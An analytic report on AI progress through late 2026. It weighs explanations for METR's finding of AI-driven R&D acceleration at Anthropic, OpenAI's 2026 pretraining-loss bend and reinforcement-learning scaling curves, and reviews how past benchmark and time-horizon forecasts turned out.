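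METR's staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts AECI growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

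Readers can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public chart of released models could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change in the trend. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a compromise that also fits well, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

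The writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. On this account, the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Since each company had one speed-up of about the same size, the simplest explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the first speed-up.

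The scores in Epoch AI's September data broadly fit these dates. Anthropic's scores rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's scores rose about 17 points a year both from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. These rates depend on the choice of endpoints, but they show Anthropic's progress speeding up while OpenAI's stayed steady.

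This explanation has a weakness too. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, at least half a year before its trend changed. So nostalgebraist has to argue that the trend changed when Anthropic scaled the method up, not when it first used it. That is plausible, but testing it would require figures for Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning, which are private.

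METR partly accepted this point when it said that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its estimate of 80% applies to the acceleration under way when it did the study. When it included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times, as one would expect if some developers had already sped up during the earlier period. METR suggested two other reasons, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks. The two indexes may also differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced maths.

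The public evidence is inconclusive, but it supports a real acceleration at Anthropic better than it supports any particular cause. The case for AI-driven research depends heavily on data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The cause matters for forecasting because a method that reaches one company after another gives each a single boost, whereas AI systems that speed up their own improvement could keep raising the rate of progress.

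### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Once reasoning training existed, researchers could study it with small runs, as they had studied pretraining. OpenAI's announcement of o1 already included a chart in which accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) made the first large public attempt at a formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.) They fitted

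R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting score and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the highest score the training method can reach, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

The ceiling A makes this curve less forgiving than a scaling law for pretraining. Consider two hypothetical training methods that both start from a score of 20%, with B = 1:

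| Compute (GPU-hours) | Method with A = 52% and C_mid = 1,000 | Method with A = 61% and C_mid = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 60% |

A developer who compared the methods only at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one. Fitting the whole curve can prevent this mistake, if the runs are long enough to show each method's trend.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. This is only a twofold extrapolation, compared with roughly a thousandfold in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result is little evidence that the formula can predict performance on unfamiliar tasks.

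"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" found that most design choices affected how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision for the calculations in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from about 52% to 61%. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from the earlier curve. Like pretraining, reinforcement learning is therefore predictable only for a method that someone has already found and tuned.

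Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how the gains depend on model size in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems and found that a power law described the results well. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but the advantage of size seemed to level off.

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that such trends exist but doubts that developers can afford to follow them. He cites OpenAI's o1 chart, in which a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to produce the first gain. He estimated that it would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one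 GPT generation to the next.

Part of Ord's explanation is that each attempt provides little information. During pretraining, a model receives a correction for every token. In reasoning training, it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. Ord also thinks much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers. On one set of hard maths problems, he attributed only 6 percentage points of the gain to better performance with the same number of tokens. But a model has to learn to use a long answer well, so the training also accounts for some of the rest.

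His argument suggests that the early gains took unusually little compute. According to notes in Epoch AI's data, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4, released in July 2025. A company can increase a small reinforcement learning budget tenfold without much effect on its total costs. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the compute, another tenfold increase requires more than five times as much compute overall.

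If Ord were right and nothing else had improved, progress should have slowed in 2026. Instead, the best ECI scores kept rising at about 14 points a year until at least June. That is evidence against an early slowdown, but his reading of the o1 chart could still be right, because companies could have found more efficient methods or improved their base models.

### How to tell whether the break was foreseeable

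OpenAI could use its own records to help determine whether the break in the trend was predictable. If its researchers used small runs in early 2024 to predict o1's scores and were roughly right, insiders could foresee the break several months ahead. Accurate forecasts from 2022, before anyone had large reasoning runs to extrapolate from, would be much stronger evidence that it was predictable.

Outsiders could try the method on base models from 2022 and 2023 with public parameters, giving several sizes the same modern reasoning training. Newer base models would be less suitable because their training text may include reasoning written by o1 and its successors.

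If older base models improved nearly as much from reinforcement learning as newer ones, the method could have worked in 2023, and its arrival depended on when someone decided to try it at scale. If the gains appeared only below a certain pretraining loss, its arrival depended largely on compute. In that case, a forecaster could have used a few STaR experiments at different model sizes to estimate when base models would be good enough.

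The same experiment could test a possible early warning of these gains. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but that the base models often solved more when each had hundreds. Before training the older models, researchers could record how many problems each one solves in 1,000 attempts. If that number predicted the later gains across model sizes, forecasters in 2023 could have estimated the size of the jump, even without knowing when a company would make it.

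## Whether pretraining broke its trend in 2026

Reasoning training raised capability scores in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but the broad capability indexes kept rising at the same pace as before.

The evidence is a set of measurements that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. OpenAI had tested 13 of its base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. He wrote that deciding to publish took some thought, because competitors can see from the numbers where OpenAI stands, but that he considered shared safety measures more urgent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. This report adds the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each loss implies for the correct next token.

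| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

The increase from 40% to 47% looks small for such a large change in ability. Anyone who thinks compression underlies intelligence would expect that, because the last reductions in loss are the hardest to achieve.

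### A line with a bend in it

Cotra and Denain fitted the loss trend with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later rate four to ten times the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

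The 0.022 averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within a year or so of each other, and then almost stopped falling. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, was only about 0.006 lower, and Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. GPT-5.5 scored about the same more than a year later, so the big improvement on OpenAI's own best result came after GPT-5.5.

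A straight line was already generous to the old trend, because standard scaling laws imply that progress should slow down. If a developer divides compute efficiently between parameters and data, the 2022 formula becomes

L = E + k · C^(−0.154)

where E is the floor, k is a constant and C is training compute. Suppose compute grows by the same factor every year. The part of the loss above the floor then shrinks by the same percentage every year, and since there is less of it each time, the yearly fall gets smaller.

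The formula can also be used to calculate how fast effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) must have grown to produce each slope. The answer depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which outsiders don't know. These figures start from a loss of 0.90.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute at 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3.5× |
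| 0.3 | 1.3× | 7× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 25× |

For comparison, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that compute and methods together increased effective compute about 14-fold a year between 2014 and 2023. So the pace of 2026 may have been fairly normal, and the years before it were unusually slow. The calculation is rough, because the exponent comes from ordinary text and OpenAI probably made some of its models smaller than it could have, to keep running costs down. But it suggests that an explanation of the bend has to account for the standstill as well as the fall.

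### More compute or better methods

More compute or better methods could have produced the new rate. If OpenAI had kept its methods fixed, a year of progress at that rate would have required 3.5 to 25 times more compute, which is possible for a company that had been using less than it could. GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model could lower the loss when the others were stuck.

Better methods are just as plausible an explanation. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, as saying that compute efficiency, more than the absolute amount of compute, appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to put in the training mixture. That change would make OpenAI's result harder to interpret, because its test text is code.

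METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause at Anthropic, but we can infer little from this about a company whose pretraining had not advanced for years.

Raschka has asked for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle this. If the 2026 models lie on a curve through GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, compute was the main cause. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better methods. OpenAI could publish this chart without revealing how much compute it used, by plotting each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, as it did in 2023.

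### How much could AI researchers have contributed?

METR's work at Anthropic makes AI help with research an obvious candidate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help a given acceleration requires. She had not worked on METR's study of Anthropic or seen the unredacted version, and her argument uses only simple assumptions:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and better methods together. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace takes methods that improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.
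2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up in labour might be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well.

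By the same reasoning, a sevenfold acceleration would require methods to improve 10 to 13 times as fast and labour to speed up 100 to 170 times, even before the easy ideas run out. That labour speedup is at least eight times what Anthropic's staff report. AI help therefore can't plausibly explain the whole ratio of seven, though it could explain a twofold acceleration that forms part of it.

The timing is also a problem for the idea that AI tools started the fall. A base model released in February 2026 uses methods found earlier, and dprkay guesses that new methods take perhaps three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training. The tools of mid-to-late 2025 would therefore have had to start the fall, though later tools could more easily have kept it going. An assessment of OpenAI like METR's at Anthropic could check this, especially if it recorded when each change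 to the pretraining recipe was first tested and how much of the work AI systems had done.

### Two years of work released at once

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, called this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticised METR's analysis for omitting it.

The account relies on public information. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date is close to the February break in METR's trend. The base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came another five or six months later, by gw's estimate. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the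 improvements it had saved up, and then train one or more larger models on computing capacity it already owned but had not used for pretraining.

This explanation fits the flat stretch better than any other, and it makes the ratio of seven much less alarming. Loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026. If the work was only late, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's two slopes.

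gw's account has weaknesses, which gw partly acknowledged by not claiming it was definitely true. Brockman was describing his own company's product, and executives often make claims like "two years of research" at launches. The account also explains why the improvements arrived together better than it explains where they came from. Some of the methods in the backlog may have been ordinary human work from 2024, as gw supposes, but AI systems may have helped find others a few months before release.

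Its clearest prediction is that loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare capacity. An acceleration driven by AI research should instead continue, or get faster, unless new ideas become harder to find too quickly.

### Could the measurements be misleading?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of the chart was an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible. Such an artefact could arise in several ways, which don't all have the same effect.

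The first is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for it. If a model needs fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information and the loss per token goes up. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer, at a loss of 0.91 each, for a total of 910. If the new one needs 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.96 per token. An uncorrected chart would then hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In this hypothetical case, correcting for the tokenizer would make the earlier trend steeper and reduce METR's ratio from seven to about four. It would barely change the fall in 2026, because OpenAI switched tokenizers two years earlier.

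Ord also worried that recent models had trained on more code. Ivanov's comparison of different kinds of text only partly answers this, because each of the three collections compared combined three datasets, and results on individual datasets didn't always agree as well. OpenAI's chart uses only one dataset, from a single company's codebase.

OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. A small sample alone is unlikely to produce a steady fall across several models, since every model is tested on the same passages and an odd passage affects them all. But a small sample is more likely to be unrepresentative. The age of the sample could also matter. OpenAI gave its figures for its "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that the dataset has changed over the years. If the current one contains recent code, newer models have an advantage simply because their training data covers newer software.

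There is at least no sign that OpenAI chose this type of test to make its 2026 results look good. According to a Weights & Biases report on GPT-4.5's training, the company's core metric was already loss on internal code deliberately excluded from training.

OpenAI could remove most of these doubts with little extra work. It has already measured the 13 base models, so it could presumably test them all again on several kinds of text written after the newest model's training data ended, and report the loss per byte. If the bend also appeared in prose and in other people's code, that would rule out the artefact explanation.

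### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. Loss falls over time on both companies' charts, but the charts use different text, so one can compare whether the curves bend but not their values or slopes.

In an update to its November analysis, reported by Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought the difference might arise partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

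This is about what one would expect if both companies sped up somewhat and OpenAI was also catching up. Neither delayed work at OpenAI nor a quirk of its test code can explain a bend at Anthropic. But if AI help or newly discovered methods had made pretraining progress seven times faster everywhere, the bend at Anthropic should be obvious, because METR had judged AI help there to be large. A third curve, such as one from Google, would help a good deal in deciding between these explanations.

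### Why the capability indexes stayed straight

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sharp fall in loss should also have caused a break in the capability trend. METR found no such break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) had described the MCI two weeks earlier, along with METR's concern that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

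Three of the same researchers proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. As Techkoll describes it, they think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, meaning the text they write while working on a problem. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. The ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so both kinds of progress raise their scores, whereas writing out reasoning does not improve perplexity. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, leaving the overall rate of improvement about the same. METR says such notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports and do not necessarily represent the view of the whole organisation.

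The first half of this is well supported. Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. The second half requires that the slowdown in one kind of progress happened to cancel the speed-up in the other. If the ECI rises 15 points a year throughout, and pretraining's contribution grew sevenfold in 2026, that contribution can't have been more than about two points a year before the break, or it would exceed the total afterwards.

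Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o suggests a much larger effect. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score ten points higher. At that ratio, nine months of the 2026 trend would add about 42 points, or nearly three years of ordinary progress. Even if half of the ten points came from other improvements, the indexes should have jumped by about 20. Either a lower loss improves a model less once it can reason at length, or some of the fall in loss is specific to OpenAI's code, or the indexes don't measure some of the improvement.

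The last possibility deserves some weight. dprkay suggested that such indexes may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. The ECI's frontier also tracks the best model from any company, so one company could catch up without changing the frontier's trend.

METR's explanation is easy to test on OpenAI's models. Researchers could run models from before and after February 2026 on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output tokens, then raise the limit in steps. If the explanation is right, the trend should bend under the strict limit and straighten as the limit rises.

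### What the three views can take from the data

The next forecast depends heavily on how one explains the bend. Starting from a loss of 0.76, the window in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities could be a few months or a few years away.

| Assumed fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the trend before 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.041, the average since GPT-4 | 1.5 years | 2 years |
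| 0.156, the trend in 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

Believers in scale can cite the mathematics results as evidence that loss tracks something important, although people matched those results to a loss of 0.76 only afterwards. Pachocki improved on this by forecasting a window of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he didn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the forecast. Someone with only a scaling law and a chart of the industry's compute would also have missed both the standstill and the fall, because predicting them required knowing what one company was doing with its chips.

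People who think discoveries can't be foreseen can point to the bend, which no published trend anticipated. But someone could still have seen it coming, and if gw is right, it surprised only outsiders.

The idea of a steady total fits OpenAI's loss badly and the ECI well. One company's pretraining depends on a few large runs, so luck has little chance to average out. The ECI draws on several companies and every stage of training, and its trend hardly changed. That trend may not stay steady if AI systems are now finding methods faster than people did, because the historical rate would then be too low. OpenAI's next few base models will help show whether this is happening, because a backlog runs out. If the loss were still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, that would be very hard to attribute to work left over from 2024.

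## How forecasts of AI performance have turned out

Since 2021, forecasters have published predictions of AI test scores for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. A prediction can be wrong for three main reasons. Developers may have used more or less compute than the forecaster expected, someone may have found a new training method, or the forecaster may have misjudged what score a given method and amount of compute would produce.

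### The 2021 contest and Minerva

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
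|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of school competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH forecast had seemed bold. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and at least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which may have made them look overconfident. But Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the 50.3% that models had already reached was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

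The 50.3% result came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecasts would have been too high.

Google made Minerva by training its PaLM models further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens of this material. The researchers put worked solutions in the prompt, let the model attempt each problem many times, and took the most common final answer. Taking the most common answer helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, the right answer will nearly always be the most common over many attempts.

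Google published MATH scores for three sizes of model:

| Parameters | PaLM | With the extra training | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the smallest Minerva model, with one attempt per problem, beat the forecast of 12.7%, while the largest PaLM model fell short of it. The new methods were therefore enough to explain the miss, and scale alone was not. But going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7 points without the new methods and 25 points with them, so the total gain can't be divided neatly between scale and methods. The forecasters had little chance to foresee this, because Google researchers published their work on written reasoning and on voting in early 2022, months after the contest closed.

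Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, he listed the improvements he thought likely, such as a larger base model and better use of written reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

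Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two published models would give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Someone who knew the recent papers could evidently forecast much better one year ahead than someone who knew only the past scores, though two questions are a small sample.

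### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
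|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% probability sometimes happen, so that one result is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four such surprises are harder to attribute to chance, especially for the superforecasters, who gave the results an average probability of 9.7%.

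The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30. They weren't generally pessimistic about technology, which makes their low AI forecasts more informative.

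Minerva affected this tournament too. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the final round. Steinhardt suspected that the specialists did better at first partly because they had heard of Minerva before they answered.

### Extending the time-horizon line

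METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

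A forecaster in March 2025 could have extended the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released that February and had a time horizon of about an hour.

| Model | Seven-month line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, by November 2026 | 8 hours | about a work week |

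The 5.3-hour figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 for those since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

These differences matter more in longer-range forecasts. Going from a horizon of one hour to one working month, about 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings. The horizon would reach one month in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, but in spring 2027 if each takes 3.6 months.

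Switching to the fastest recent rate would not have solved the problem. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would have been about 150 hours by November 2026, nearly four times a 40-hour work week. The seven-month line was too low by a factor of five. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives a much better forecast of 58 hours. The result of extrapolating therefore depended on which years and tasks the forecaster chose, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure which to use.

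Some people had expected even faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5, which was released that month, was 2.3 hours at the time.

Ajeya Cotra made a more formal forecast in January 2026. Extending the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she already considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If GPT-6 Astra's work week means 40 hours, the result had reached her 80th percentile with some weeks of the year left, and her median was closer than the trend but still too low.

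Measurements at this level are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more were timed with people doing them, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time is therefore more reliable than the estimated horizon of any single model.

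Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed the easier range before 2025, so it can't explain the fast growth since then.

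In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Abilities are harder to measure this way on tasks that need judgement, because nobody can check the answers automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

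A forecaster who applies the line to ordinary work can therefore be badly wrong even if the line continues. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a benchmark task, but Naam also found that the gap was growing.

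### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
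| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, considering how much the scores changed. The respondents' uncertainty was also reasonable, since between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result across the five tests.

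The FrontierMath forecast benefited from good timing, because OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25%, around the time the survey opened. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Separately, Epoch AI's reviewer had considered a forecast of 75% reasonable in May 2025, but later thought that o3 had made too strong an impression.

The respondents forecast benchmark scores more accurately than revenue or public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The group was hardly typical, since most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

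The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is broader, surveying experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, later compared several of its forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was also above average, but the best score had already reached 53% a year before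 the deadline. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

The AI Digest's respondents made a better FrontierMath forecast than most LEAP panellists, even though they made it several months earlier, with less recent information. They expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panellists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

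Researchers with strong publication records have been no better at predicting when AI would solve the hardest problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of these researchers, in which the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because coming up with original ideas seemed to require more than solving difficult exercises.

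Very aggressive forecasts overestimated progress, though by less. Todd puts the actual pace at 70% to 90% of that in the AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Some developments have also been faster than the project expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic very unexpected and calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

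### What caused the misses

| Forecast | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Too low | New methods, in Minerva |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Too low | Mostly a new method, in Chinchilla |
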